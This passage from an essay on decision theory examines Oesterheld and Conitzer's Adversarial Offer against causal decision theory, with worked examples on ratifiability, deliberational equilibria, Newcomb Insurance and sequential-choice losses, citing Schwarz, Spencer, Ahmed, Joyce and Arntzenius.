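and a suitable prize exists whenever q is greater than 1/n. With ten boxes at $1 each and a seller who is right only 20% of the time, it has to be between $1.11 and $1.25. If it is $1.20, CDT values the best box at 8 cents or more after the price. The buyer gains 20 cents four times out of five and loses his dollar the fifth time, so he loses 4 cents on average to somebody whose predictions are usually wrong.

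### Rock-paper-scissors, and two similar cases

Rock-paper-scissors has much the same structure, as Oesterheld and Conitzer observe. An opponent who can guess a player's throw will make the throw that beats it. Suppose she offers him slightly favourable odds: he collects W when he wins, pays L when he loses, and nobody pays for a draw. He may also decline to play. Let r, p and s be his credences that she will throw rock, paper and scissors. Then

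U(paper) = W × r − L × s

U(scissors) = W × p − L × r

U(rock) = W × s − L × p

The three credences add up to 1, so the three values add up to W − L, and at least one throw is worth (W − L)/3 or more. If W is even slightly larger than L, he should play according to CDT.

Opponents who would profit from this offer already exist. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that predicts people's throws from their earlier ones, using data from other players. By October 2020 it had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61% more often than it lost. At that rate, a player who pays $1 for each loss would need to receive $1.61 for each win to break even. If the program's owner offered $1.50, a follower of CDT would value the best throw at about 17 cents or more. But in 261 rounds that were not draws, a typical player would collect $150 and pay out $161. The record probably overstates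 how predictable people are when they have money at stake, since visitors to a free website have little reason to be careful. But the owner could lower the offer to $1.10, and followers of CDT who had no unpredictable way of choosing would still accept.

Stuart Armstrong independently described a game very similar to the Adversarial Offer, in which the player may say "zero", say "one" or leave. If he says a number and a nearly perfect predictor has predicted it, he loses 1 unit of utility and plays again. If she has predicted the other number, he gains 3 and the game ends. By the averaging argument, he must think there is at least a 50% chance that she did not predict one of the numbers, so CDT assigns saying that number an expected utility of at least 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. Armstrong objects that the player never learns. However many rounds he loses, he can still split his credence between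 the two predictions, and the calculation comes out the same. But this calculation treats each round separately. A player who foresaw a long run of losses would have a causal reason to leave at once, because playing now exposes him to them. The Adversarial Offer avoids this complication because it involves only one choice.

In a third case, the Frustrater, the player pays nothing. *An argument against causal decision theory* (Spencer 2021) takes the case from an earlier paper by Spencer and Wells. The player may take box A, box B or an envelope that she knows contains $40. The boxes contain $100 between them. If the predictor expected her to take A, he put all of it in B, and if he expected her to take B, he put all of it in A. If he expected her to take the envelope, he put $50 in each box. Whatever her credences, U(A) + U(B) = $100, so at least one box is worth $50 or more to her, and CDT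 never recommends the envelope. When the predictor is almost perfect, the box she takes is almost certainly empty.

This player misses out on money she could have had, but unlike the buyer in the Adversarial Offer, she doesn't go home with less than she brought. That difference matters little to someone who cares only about money, because giving up a $40 envelope for a box is the same trade as paying $40 for the box.

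### The argument in numbered premises

The case against CDT can be put like this:

1. The Adversarial Offer is possible. A seller could predict a follower of CDT well enough to profit from it.
2. In the Adversarial Offer, CDT tells the buyer to buy a box.
3. Buying either box is irrational.
4. So CDT sometimes tells people to do something irrational, and it is false as a theory of rational choice.

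The conclusion follows only if CDT is supposed to cover such cases. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider the objection that it isn't, and that the argument is like judging a car by how it performs underwater. They don't expect many decision theorists to accept this defence, because the Adversarial Offer closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which is supposed to show CDT's merits. Even if CDT didn't apply to the Adversarial Offer, they would still want a theory that did, since some agents, such as computer programs, are predictable.

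Premise 1 requires little accuracy, but the buyer must also believe that the seller is that accurate about him. Neal questions whether a player could believe this in a related game, in which CDT's advice also reverses as the player leans one way or the other. He accepts that a predictor could be right often enough across all the players, but doubts that a player who has watched himself go back and forth could still rationally believe that the prediction probably matches his final choice, which by then is in effect random. If Neal is right, his objection also weakens the Adversarial Offer. But the seller only has to be right slightly more than half the time, so she could still profit if the buyer's wavering left his final choice even a little predictable.

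Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, rejects premise 2 because, he says, Oesterheld and Conitzer assume a version of CDT that evaluates the boxes by the credences the buyer had before he began to deliberate. On the version Schwarz prefers, an act must have the highest expected utility at the moment of choice, and by then the buyer's credences have shifted against whichever box he is about to take. None of the buyer's options, including declining, passes this test. He also sees no appeal in the idea that buying is right, so he defends CDT by denying that it recommends the purchase.

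A causal theorist who accepts the first two premises has to defend the purchase. He can reject the conditional probabilities behind the average loss of 25 cents, and he can also argue that declining means giving up a likely profit. When somebody declines, the seller has probably predicted it, so both boxes probably contain money. If her mistakes are evenly divided between the boxes, each box has an 87.5% chance of containing $3. A person who declines therefore passes up a purchase with an expected profit of about $1.63. Two-boxers make much the same argument about the $1,000 that one-boxers give up.

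This defence is weaker than it was in Newcomb's problem, since the buyer could have kept his dollar. Followers of EDT are also not alone in thinking that the sale favours the seller. As Oesterheld and Conitzer note, she may follow CDT herself. So may an onlooker, who would bet on her side because the onlooker's own choice has no effect on what is in the boxes. The buyer would agree if the customer were anyone else, and he will agree about his own purchase as soon as he has paid, so the only judgement in favour of the purchase is the one he makes while choosing.

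Spencer offers an argument for something like premise 3 that does not depend on EDT's probabilities. He thinks arguing from intuitions about such cases has reached an impasse, so he starts from a general principle. A rational agent, he says, always strictly prefers facing a decision that she knows includes an option worth $n to facing one in which she knows every option is worth the same smaller sum. Suppose she can choose between a room where she gets $35 and a room where she faces the Frustrater and could take the $40 envelope. The principle implies that a rational agent prefers the second room. But an agent who knows that she always follows CDT expects to take a box there and probably to find it empty, so she prefers the first. In one of Spencer's examples the predictor is less reliable, and she values the second room at $26, which is still less than $35.

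Spencer does not criticise her preference for the $35, which is sensible given what she knows she would do in the second room. He concludes that her disposition to take a box is at fault, because a perfectly rational agent would never need protecting from her own future choices. Causal theorists have no obvious reason to reject his principle, which compares sums of money that the agent knows she could get and uses no evidence about predictions. If they accept it, they can still deny that CDT would have her take a box in the second room, which is the kind of objection Schwarz makes to premise 2.

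## What should the buyer believe about the boxes while still undecided?

Schwarz's objection depends on how the buyer's credences change while he decides. Suppose he first thinks that the seller probably predicted he would take box 1. Box 2 then looks better, and he begins to lean towards it. But he knows that she is good at predicting him, so his leaning is a reason to think she predicted box 2, and now box 1 looks better. Causal theorists knew about this problem decades before Oesterheld and Conitzer described their seller, and some have worked out in detail how someone in this position should deliberate.

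### Death in Damascus

Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced the standard example in 1978, in one of the papers that founded CDT. A man in Damascus knows he has an appointment with Death at midnight. He can stay or go to Aleppo, and he will escape if Death looks in the wrong city. Death is good at predicting where he will be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that whichever city he decides on, he has evidence that he would be better off in the other.

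Suppose Death is 90% accurate, and count survival as 1 and dying as 0. If the man is sure he will go to Aleppo, he thinks there is a 90% chance that Death is waiting there, so under CDT the expected value of going is 0.1 and that of staying is 0.9. If he then becomes sure he will stay, the two values swap. This reversal is called decision instability, and it doesn't arise in Newcomb's problem.

In Death in Damascus, EDT gives each city a value of 0.1 and is indifferent between them. Nobody could reasonably blame the man for choosing either, since he has no safe alternative. The buyer in the Adversarial Offer, however, can safely keep his dollar. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that the two cases are similar, but add that Death in Damascus is not designed to produce an expected financial loss.

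Andy Egan's 2007 case comes closer. An assassin is deciding whether to pull the trigger, and knows that pulling it would be evidence of a brain lesion that ruins his aim. If he expects to shoot, he expects to miss, so holding his fire looks better. But once he expects to hold his fire, he has little reason to think he has the lesion, and shooting looks better. Egan argued that CDT gives the assassin the wrong advice, and several accounts of how an unstable agent should deliberate began as replies to him.

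### Does any option still look best once he has chosen it?

Richard Jeffrey proposed testing an act by the beliefs the agent would have if he had finally decided on it. An act that still ranks first by those beliefs is ratifiable. Jeffrey wanted the test to make EDT recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Paul Weirich and Harper later combined it with CDT's way of ranking acts. On their version, A is ratifiable if, for every alternative B,

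Σ P(K | A) × u(A & K) ≥ Σ P(K | A) × u(B & K)

The sum on the left is V(A). The sum on the right is the value B would have under the beliefs that choosing A would give the agent. The test therefore compares an act with its alternatives while holding fixed the evidence that the act provides.

In Newcomb's problem, only two-boxing passes, because it stays $1,000 ahead whichever choice the player is sure he will make.

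In the Adversarial Offer, whichever option the buyer is sure he will take, another has a higher expected value. The table shows these values on two assumptions: when the seller is wrong about someone who buys a box, she expected him to buy the other one, and when she is wrong about someone who declines, she is equally likely to have expected him to buy either box.

| He is sure he will | U(box 1) | U(box 2) | U(nothing) |
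|---|---|---|---|
| buy box 1 | −$0.25 | $1.25 | $0 |
| buy box 2 | $1.25 | −$0.25 | $0 |
| buy nothing | $1.63 | $1.63 | $0 |

If the buyer is sure he will buy one box, the other looks best to him, and if he is sure he will decline, both boxes look better than declining. The pattern of the seller's mistakes affects the exact values but not these rankings. Box 2 is full whenever she predicted box 1, so a buyer who is sure he will buy box 1 must think box 2 is at least 75% likely to be full, which makes it worth at least $1.25. A buyer who is sure he will decline must think the same of each box, because both are full whenever she predicted that he would buy nothing.

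So neither buying nor declining passes the test. The man in Damascus would have a ratifiable option if he could toss a coin that Death could not predict, but the Adversarial Offer rules out such coins. The Stanford Encyclopedia treats the question of what an agent should do when no option is ratifiable, or when several are, as an open problem for CDT.

### Deliberating until the values settle

Brian Skyrms treated the wavering itself as a process that might come to rest. He discussed it in 1982 with a story about a mean demon, which has the same form as Death in Damascus, and returned to it in 1990. Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce later used versions of the idea in their replies to Egan. In outline, deliberational CDT has the agent go through these steps:

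1. He calculates U for each act from his present credences.
2. He becomes somewhat more inclined towards the act that looks better.
3. He treats his new inclination as evidence about the prediction and updates his credences.
4. He repeats the process until another round would change nothing.

For the two boxes, let x (which stood for the prize in earlier formulas) now be the buyer's credence that he will buy box 1. Set declining aside for the moment, so that his credence in buying box 2 is 1 − x, and assume again that the seller's mistakes fall on the other box. Box 1 contains money if she predicted box 2. That has a probability of 0.25 if he is going to buy box 1 and 0.75 if he is going to buy box 2, so

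P(money in box 1) = 0.25x + 0.75(1 − x) = 0.75 − 0.5x

Multiplying by the $3 prize and subtracting the $1 price gives the value of box 1, and the same steps give the value of box 2:

U(box 1) = 1.25 − 1.5x

U(box 2) = −0.25 + 1.5x

Suppose he starts out leaning strongly towards box 1, at x = 0.9. Box 1 is then worth −$0.10 to him and box 2 is worth $1.10, so he shifts towards box 2. Suppose, for example, that he changes x each round by one-sixth of the difference in dollars. That takes x down to 0.7, where the boxes are worth $0.20 and $0.80, and then to 0.6, where they are worth $0.35 and $0.65. Each round halves the remaining distance to x = ½, where both boxes are worth $0.50 and he has no reason to move further.

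For this to work, he has to adjust his inclinations gradually. If he switched immediately to whichever box looked better, he would alternate forever between being certain he would choose one and being certain he would choose the other. The boxes needn't be identical, though. If box 1 always held an extra cent, the two boxes would have equal value at x ≈ 0.503.

The two values add up to $1 at every stage, so declining never looks best. Letting him decline again doesn't change where he ends up, because the more likely he thinks he is to decline, the more attractive buying a box becomes. If he gave declining a credence of ½ and each box a credence of ¼, he would think it quite likely that she had filled both boxes, and each would be worth about $1.06 to him.

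Schwarz objected to the use of credences from before deliberation, but Oesterheld and Conitzer's proof also covers the credences the buyer ends up with. Deliberation only lowers the value of the better box to the minimum that the proof allows, so CDT still recommends a purchase. To avoid this, a causal theorist has to add something else, such as Schwarz's rule that an act must be ratifiable.

Isaac Levi would say the procedure can't start, because he thought that a person who is still deliberating has no degrees of belief about what he will do, and so there is no x. Joyce replied that CDT doesn't need such credences, but that a deliberating agent may legitimately have them. He also argued that an agent who regards herself as free need not base her beliefs about her own acts on earlier evidence of what she will do. On this view, a buyer who has picked box 1 nine times out of ten doesn't have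 to start at x = 0.9. Levi's position wouldn't keep the buyer from losing money, because the proof uses only the buyer's credences about the seller's prediction.

### What the settled beliefs leave out

When x is ½, the seller's accuracy has no effect on how much the boxes are worth to the buyer. If her accuracy is q, his credence that box 1 contains money is

(1 − q) × ½ + q × ½ = ½

So he values each box at $0.50 whether she is right 51% of the time or 99% of the time. On average, people who buy a box gain 47 cents in the first case and lose 97 cents in the second.

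He has not forgotten how good she is, and his beliefs are consistent. At 75% accuracy, they are as follows:

| | She predicted box 1 | She predicted box 2 |
|---|---|---|
| He buys box 1 | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| He buys box 2 | 12.5% | 37.5% |

Each column adds up to 50%, so each box looks as likely to be full as empty. The buyer makes a profit only in the two 12.5% cells, so he also believes there is a 75% chance that he will pay for an empty box. Under CDT, he evaluates each purchase using the column totals. Deliberation has given him the right beliefs about the boxes, but it hasn't shown that the column totals are the right probabilities to act on. EDT and CDT have disagreed on that point since Newcomb's problem.

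### Can the seller foresee how his indecision will end?

Schwarz thinks the buyer should remain undecided, rather than pick a box, once the two values are equal. On his version of CDT, an agent with no ratifiable act should be stably undecided, meaning that no definite option looks better to him than his present indecision. Whether the buyer can satisfy this condition depends on how much the seller can foresee.

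Suppose first that she foresees only that he will be undecided between the boxes. She has to guess how the indecision will end, and she is right half the time. He therefore gets a full box half the time, and his average gain is

½ × $3 − $1 = $0.50

Being undecided is worth as much to the buyer as buying either box and more than declining, so his indecision is stable. Schwarz points out that the buyer also does better than followers of EDT, who decline and get nothing.

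Now suppose the seller can also foresee, with her usual 75% accuracy, which box the buyer will end up taking. He then expects to lose 25 cents by remaining undecided and taking whichever box he ends up with. By his own credences, each box is still worth $0.50 and declining is still worth $0, so buying either box or declining looks better than staying undecided. Schwarz concludes that this version has no equilibrium, meaning no stable choice or state of indecision. Schwarz still finds it intuitively better to buy nothing than to buy a box. He would also understand someone who said that the norms of rationality don't apply here, so that no option is permitted or forbidden.

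Foresight doesn't always have this effect. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* works through both kinds of predictor for Newcomb Insurance, a game of Ahmed's. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box contains $100 if the predictor expected the player to take it alone. The player also bets on whether her prediction was right. A bet on "right" wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet on "wrong" wins $75 or loses $25. If he makes both choices at once, his total winnings are:

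| | She predicted one box | She predicted both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bets on "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bets on "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bets on "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bets on "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

If she foresees only his indecision, he should be evenly undecided between the two rows in which he bets on "wrong". Their four payoffs average $75, and this state is stable because no single row looks better. If she can also foresee how the indecision will end, the same state would bring him $75 or −$25, an average of $25, and it is no longer stable. But he can be evenly undecided between the two rows in which he bets on "right". He then expects $125 or $25, which also averages $75, and again no single row looks better. In this game her foresight changes which state of indecision is stable, whereas in the Adversarial Offer it leaves no stable state.

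The $0.50 profit doesn't show that the buyer would profit against the seller Oesterheld and Conitzer describe. They stipulate that she predicts his actual choice correctly 75% of the time, but a seller who has to guess how his indecision ends is right only half the time. The profit comes from this drop in accuracy, and he would have made just as much without deliberating if her forecasts had been coin tosses. Schwarz's first case is better understood as a doubt about whether anybody could predict such a buyer well enough, much like Neal's doubt about a related game.

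The seller wouldn't have to predict the buyer very well. With a $3 prize, she breaks even when she is right about two-thirds of undecided buyers, and a smaller prize would lower that to nearly half. Many people probably settle their indecision by habit, perhaps by taking the box on the left, and she could learn those habits even if they couldn't describe them.

Telling the buyer to remain undecided also has a practical problem. If he is still undecided when the seller packs up, he has bought nothing, just as if he had declined. If he could foresee this, he would expect the seller to have foreseen it too. Both boxes would then probably be full, and he would want to buy one.

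### What he must believe and what he may do

Joyce's version of deliberational CDT lets the buyer act. It separates what an agent must believe from what he must do. Before acting, the agent must take account of all the freely available evidence about what each act would cause, including his own inclinations. In the Adversarial Offer, that brings the buyer to x = ½. The theory then requires only that he choose an act with the highest U by those beliefs. Since the boxes are tied, he may take either. The ½ describes what he expects to do, and he need not randomise.

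Joyce's formulation of CDT in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* (2009) fits this reading. Buying box 1 indicates that the box is empty, but under his formulation this doesn't count against buying it, because the purchase doesn't cause the box to be empty.

Arntzenius thinks that deliberation should end instead in what he and David Wallace describe as a mixed decision. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that in many cases their proposal relies on an incorrect calculation of expected utility, and tentatively prefers Joyce's account. In the Adversarial Offer, for example, an even mixture is worth $0.50 if the buyer averages the values of the two boxes, but −$0.25 if he averages what he expects to happen when the seller can foresee his choice.

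Ahmed and Ralph Wedgwood reject both accounts because they think deliberation should settle on one option. Brad Armendt disagrees in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (2019). He applies Skyrms's method to Death in Damascus and similar problems and concludes that instability causes no difficulty for CDT. That conclusion is easier to accept for the man in Damascus, whose chance of surviving is at most one in ten, than for a buyer who could have kept his dollar. Solomon defends causal theorists in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* but regards their response to pure decision instability as an open problem.

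### Does it matter that he will regret it?

A buyer who follows Joyce's advice knows that he will regret his purchase. Joyce thinks it can be rational to do something one is certain to regret. Arntzenius disagrees, and in *No Regrets* (2007) he defends the principle that nobody who decides rationally can know in advance that she will wish she had chosen differently. He calls this Piaf's maxim, after Edith Piaf's song.

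He supports the maxim with a principle he calls Desire Reflection. Write D₁(X) for how desirable X is to someone now and D₂(X) for how desirable it will be to her later. The principle requires that

D₁(X) = expected value, now, of D₂(X)

Suppose someone would pay 10 cents today to change Thursday's order from orange juice to coffee, and knows that tomorrow she will pay 10 cents to change it back. She violates the principle, and a merchant could make 20 cents from her. She could see this coming and refuse the first trade, but Arntzenius still finds such foreseeable changes of desire deeply worrying. He needs only a weaker form of the principle, which says that new evidence alone should not produce violations. To support it, he imagines a friend who starts with the agent's beliefs and values and then learns more. The agent should surely take this friend's advice, and her better-informed future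 self is in the same position as the friend.

EDT violates even the weaker principle. In Arntzenius's small-scale Newcomb problem, the opaque box holds $10 or nothing and the other box always holds $1. With a 90% accurate predictor, the expected value under EDT is $9 for taking only the opaque box and $2 for taking both. The player enters her choice on a computer and sees what is in the boxes before the choice is carried out. If she sees $10 in the opaque box, taking both is worth $11 to her and taking one is worth $10. If she sees that it is empty, taking both is worth $1 and taking one is worth nothing. So a player who follows EDT knows in advance that she will come to prefer taking both, whatever she sees, while CDT recommends taking both from the start.

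The buyer in the Adversarial Offer satisfies the equation for each box. At x = ½, box 1 is worth $0.50 to him. That value will fall to −$0.25 if he buys box 1 and rise to $1.25 if he buys box 2. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the average is $0.50, the box's present value. The same holds for box 2. He is still certain to regret his choice, because whichever box he buys falls in value. The purchase therefore violates Piaf's maxim but not Desire Reflection. This fits with Arntzenius's view. He argues that CDT satisfies the weaker form of Desire Reflection, and then takes up decision instability as a separate and real problem for the theory.

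A critic also can't easily object that the buyer would regret the purchase, because by CDT's standards he would regret declining too. Declining isn't ratifiable either, so Piaf's maxim rules out all three options and can't help him choose.

The size of the regret doesn't clearly favour declining either. On the assumptions behind the earlier table, declining brings slightly more regret. A buyer who has taken box 1 thinks the best alternative would have been $1.50 better ($1.25 compared with −$0.25), while one who has declined thinks a purchase would have been about $1.63 better. But if half of the seller's mistakes about people who buy a box are predictions that they will buy nothing, the figure for buying rises to about $1.88 and buying brings more regret, although the buyer's average loss is still 25 cents.

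## Can the theory lead to a certain loss over two decisions?

The buyer in the Adversarial Offer can foresee that he will regret any purchase, and Oesterheld and Conitzer use this to turn his average loss into a certain one, which does not depend on the disputed notion of expected value. A seller who could predict perfectly would already guarantee a loss with the original offer. A seller who is right only 75% of the time might let the buyer return his box for a refund, less a small fee. The buyer would accept, since the box is worth only 75 cents to him once he has bought it. But a buyer who knew the rules in advance would see that buying and returning a box only costs him the fee, so he wouldn't buy. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore put the extra choice before the purchase.

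### Paying to cancel the sale

Their second case, Adversarial Offer with Opt-Out, runs over three days:

- On Sunday, the seller predicts what the buyer would do if she offered him the boxes, and fills them by the usual rule.
- On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale if he pays her $0.20.
- On Tuesday, if he hasn't paid, she offers him the two boxes at $1 each.

By refusing both offers, he can make sure that he loses nothing. A follower of CDT pays the 20 cents.

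On Monday he knows that if he doesn't pay, he will follow CDT on Tuesday and buy a box, though he may not know which. Suppose he thinks it equally likely that she predicted box 1 and box 2. If she predicted box 1, there is a 75% chance that he will buy box 1 and lose $1, and a 25% chance that he will buy box 2 and gain $2. In that case, not paying is worth

0.75 × (−$1) + 0.25 × $2 = −$0.25

and it is worth the same if she predicted box 2. So

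U(not paying) = ½ × (−$0.25) + ½ × (−$0.25) = −$0.25

U(paying) = −$0.20

He uses his plain credences about the boxes on both days. On Tuesday he evaluates one particular box, which he thinks is as likely to be full as empty, and calculates an expected value of $0.50. On Monday he evaluates not paying, which requires him to forecast what he will buy. He treats that purchase like any other uncertain event, so he gets the same figure as an outside observer.

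He would pay any fee below 25 cents. If the prize were $2.02 instead of $3, he would expect to lose nearly 50 cents on Tuesday and would pay up to 49 cents to avoid it. But the seller doesn't profit from adding the Monday offer. With the $3 prize, Tuesday's sale would bring her 25 cents on average, so if she cares only about money, she will hope he refuses to pay.

The case also depends on the buyer being unable to commit on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday. If he could, he would escape the certain loss, but under CDT he would commit to buying a box, because the seller has already made her prediction. The case further assumes that the seller doesn't try to predict whether he will pay on Monday, so he learns nothing about the boxes by refusing to pay.

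Only Tuesday's choice has to follow CDT. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that a buyer who followed EDT on Monday, and knew he would follow CDT on Tuesday, would also pay. They also imagine that the buyer's wife, who shares his beliefs and his bank account, makes Monday's decision. She would pay too, and her choice is hard to fault, so if anyone makes a mistake, it is the buyer, because he would buy a box on Tuesday.

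### Newcomb Insurance in two stages

Ahmed had already used Newcomb Insurance to make a more general complaint about how followers of CDT handle a series of choices. In his version, the player makes the two choices one after the other, betting on the prediction before anyone opens the opaque box. The payoffs divide into money from the boxes and money from the bet:

| | She predicted one box | She predicted both boxes |
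|---|---|---|
| One box, bets on "right" | $100 + $25 = $125 | $0 − $75 = −$75 |
| One box, bets on "wrong" | $100 − $25 = $75 | $0 + $75 = $75 |
| Both boxes, bets on "right" | $100 − $75 = $25 | $0 + $25 = $25 |
| Both boxes, bets on "wrong" | $100 + $75 = $175 | $0 − $25 = −$25 |

The player works backwards from the bet. If the predictor is 90% accurate, a bet on "right" is worth

0.9 × $25 − 0.1 × $75 = $15

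whichever boxes he has taken, and a bet on "wrong" is worth −$15. CDT and EDT both recommend betting on "right" whenever her accuracy is above 75%.

So when he chooses between the boxes, he already knows he will bet on "right", and only the first and third rows are live possibilities. If p is his credence that she predicted one box, then

U(one box) = p × $125 − (1 − p) × $75 = p × $200 − $75

U(both boxes) = $25

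The player should take one box if p is above ½ and both if it is below. Leaning towards an act makes it look better here, because a player who leans towards taking one box has reason to think the predictor expected him to do so.

Whichever he chooses, another plan would have paid him exactly $50 more, whatever she predicted. If he takes one box and bets on "right", he does worse than if he had taken both and bet on "wrong". If he takes both and bets on "right", he gets a certain $25, when taking one and betting on "wrong" would have given him a certain $75.

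Causal theorists defend two-boxing with the principle that a person should not choose an act if he knows that some identifiable alternative would leave him better off. Weirich (2015), in a review of Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, reports that Ahmed thinks anyone who accepts this principle for single choices must also accept it for sequences. Nobody should then make a series of choices that he knows will leave him worse off than some other identifiable series open to him. CDT leads to such a series in Newcomb Insurance, so Ahmed concludes that causal theorists have no good reason to hold the principle for single choices either.

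His argument does not require EDT to do better by this standard. A follower of EDT takes one box and bets on "right". This brings $105 on average, but it is $50 worse than taking both boxes and betting on "wrong", whatever the prediction was. Evidentialists can accept this, because they already reject the principle for single choices when they take one box in Newcomb's problem.

Nobody is certain to lose money in Newcomb Insurance, but Spencer changes the prizes to make a certain loss possible. The transparent box holds $10. The opaque box holds $50 if the predictor expected the player to take it alone, and a $50 debt if she expected him to take both. The bets are the same as before. A player who takes both boxes and bets on "right" is certain to lose $15. He gets $10 − $50 + $25 if the predictor was right and $10 + $50 − $75 if she was wrong. He would have been certain to gain $25 if he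 had taken only the opaque box and bet on "wrong".

If the player starts out thinking the two predictions are equally likely, CDT leads him to a certain loss of $15. He knows that he will bet on "right", so he expects taking one box to bring either $75 or −$125, an average of −$25, which is worse. A player who thinks the $50 prize is more than 55% likely takes one box instead, and gains $55 on average against a predictor that is 90% accurate.

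### Is a later choice like another person's?

Schwarz accepts the principle for single choices but not for sequences. He argues in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* that it rests on the idea of doing as well as one can in one's present situation. When the player chooses between the boxes, he has no direct control over the bet he will place later, so he should treat that bet as if someone else would place it. Schwarz compares the two choices to those of two prisoners who both confess. They would have been better off if both had kept silent, but neither could have made that happen alone, and each did as well as he could.

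The payoffs in Newcomb Insurance fit this reply. Suppose the predictor expected the player to take one box, and the player does so and bets on "right". He gets $125. He could have got $175 by taking both boxes and betting on "wrong", but that would have required changing both choices. Changing only the first would have left him with $25, and changing only the second with $75. Weirich defends CDT in much the same way, arguing that an agent directly controls only the options in front of him, so we should evaluate a sequence by evaluating each choice when the agent makes it.

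Schwarz admits that the result is strange. According to CDT, a player who settles the boxes and the bet in a single decision should bet on "wrong", while one who settles them a minute apart should bet on "right", even though nothing relevant seems to happen in that minute. He thinks the difference in control is enough to explain this.

Choosing a whole plan at once can even leave a player worse off. Schwarz, in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, adds a fair coin to Newcomb Insurance, which the player may toss to choose between one box and both. The predictor always foresees whether the player will toss the coin, but not how it will land. A player who has to choose a whole plan should toss the coin and bet on "wrong", which is worth $75 on average. A player who makes the choices one at a time may, on Schwarz's preferred version of CDT, take one box and bet on "right" for a certain $125.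 The second player follows a plan that another plan beats, but ends up richer because the predictor put more money in his box.

Spencer makes the comparison with the Prisoner's Dilemma exact by treating the player at the two stages as two people. The first begins with even credences about the opaque box. The second knows which boxes the first one took and has updated his beliefs accordingly. With a 90% predictor and Spencer's prizes, they value the four plans as follows, with the first person's figure before the second's:

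| | Bets on "right" | Bets on "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | −$25, $55 | $25, $25 |
| Takes both boxes | −$15, −$15 | $35, −$45 |

The first does better by taking both boxes, whatever the second does, and the second does better by betting on "right", whatever the first does. Together they lose $15 when they could have gained $25. Spencer thinks both choices are rational, and says cases like this convince him that a perfectly rational agent can lose money over a series of choices.

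In *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, Ahmed (2018) draws the opposite conclusion. He blames such losses on the idea that an agent should view his own acts in a special way, ignoring connections that any observer can see. A player who follows CDT disregards what his choice indicates about the prediction when he chooses between the boxes, but then uses that same evidence to decide how to bet.

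In *Escaping the Cycle*, Gallow advises causal theorists to see such results as an "intrapersonal tragedy of the commons". People who cannot bind themselves may be ruined by a series of rational acts, as a society may be when each member acts rationally. In one of his examples, a player picks box A, B or C and may then pay $60 to exchange it for the next one (A follows C). A predictor has left nothing in the box she expects him to end up with, put $100 in the box after that, and put a bill requiring him to pay $100 in the remaining box.

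Suppose he is holding A and the predictor is infallible. If he will keep it, B contains $100 and switching would leave him $40 better off. If he will switch, A contains the $100 and B is empty, so switching again leaves him $40 better off than keeping A. Under CDT he therefore switches, and he pays $60 for an empty box he could have picked for free at the start.

Schwarz doubts that this is a tragedy of the commons. He says that no such tragedy can arise among people who care only about the total good of the group, and the player wants the same total at both stages. Spencer's table seems to provide a counterexample. The two people in it also want the same total, but they still interfere with each other because they have different beliefs about the opaque box.

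### What changes between Monday and Tuesday?

Oesterheld and Conitzer agree that a person's plans can sensibly change over time. Before the predictor in Newcomb's problem has studied him, a follower of CDT would pay to commit himself to taking one box. Afterwards he takes both, because he can no longer influence what the predictor puts in the opaque one. If both boxes are transparent, followers of EDT also want to commit to one box before they look, but take both after looking. They too have a good explanation for the change, since they have learned what the boxes contain.

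Gallow gives an example in which this is costly for a follower of EDT. Someone plays a small Newcomb game on behalf of an orphan, Oliver, and may take only one of two boxes. Box L contains $100 if a 90% accurate predictor expected the player to take L, and nothing otherwise. Box M always contains $10 more than L. EDT therefore values L at $90 and M at $20. Oliver has looked inside the boxes and wants to tell the player what he saw, but the player knows that hearing it would lead him to take M. The organisers will take $60 from Oliver if the player refuses to listen. A follower of EDT still refuses and takes L, since $90 − $60 is more than $20. If the player had listened and taken L anyway, Oliver would have been $60 better off whatever the boxes held.

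So EDT can also lead to a series of choices that is certainly worse than another, but Oliver's report would have given the player new information. In the opt-out case, the buyer learns nothing about the boxes between Monday and Tuesday, and he cannot influence them on either day because the seller made her prediction on Sunday. Even his refusal to pay would give him no evidence about them, because she did not try to predict it. In Spencer's version of Newcomb Insurance, by contrast, the first choice changes the player's beliefs before he bets. Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that the buyer's view on Monday differs from his view on Tuesday only because CDT treats a present choice differently from a future one.

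A defender could answer, in the spirit of Schwarz's reply, that the buyer's control does change overnight. On Tuesday he can decide whether to buy a box, and on Monday he can only predict what he will decide. This explains why he can't simply adopt the plan of refusing both offers. It is less help in explaining why he pays. When the buyer thinks each box equally likely to be full, Spencer's method gives these values for the possible combinations (the figures are a calculation from the rules and not Spencer's own):

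| | Would buy box 1 | Would buy box 2 | Would buy nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays on Monday | −$0.20 | −$0.20 | −$0.20 |
| Doesn't pay | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0 |

The buyer assigns the same values on both days, so one figure per cell is enough and this is not a Prisoner's Dilemma. On Monday he rates the plan to buy box 1 and the plan to buy box 2 equally highly. He knows he will carry out one of them if he doesn't pay, yet he pays 20 cents to prevent it. Spencer finds the same pattern in his example of a choice between two rooms, where the agent takes a certain $35 although every combination available in the other room has a higher value. Spencer says that treating the case as a game between two selves only makes the preference more puzzling.

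The buyer's arithmetic is correct. The −$0.25 he assigned to not paying accounts for the fact that his purchase tends to match the prediction, while the $0.50 figures do not. But if that tendency is a good enough reason to pay on Monday, it is hard to see why he should disregard it on Tuesday, when he knows nothing new about the boxes.

Schwarz would not try to explain this, because he denies that CDT recommends the purchase. If the seller can't foresee how the buyer's indecision will end, the buyer should expect a profit from Tuesday and keep his 20 cents. If she can foresee it, and for some reason he expects to buy a box, Schwarz thinks he should pay the 20 cents. Schwarz says it would be "somewhat problematic" if CDT permitted choices that together guaranteed a loss.

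### How much does a Dutch book prove?

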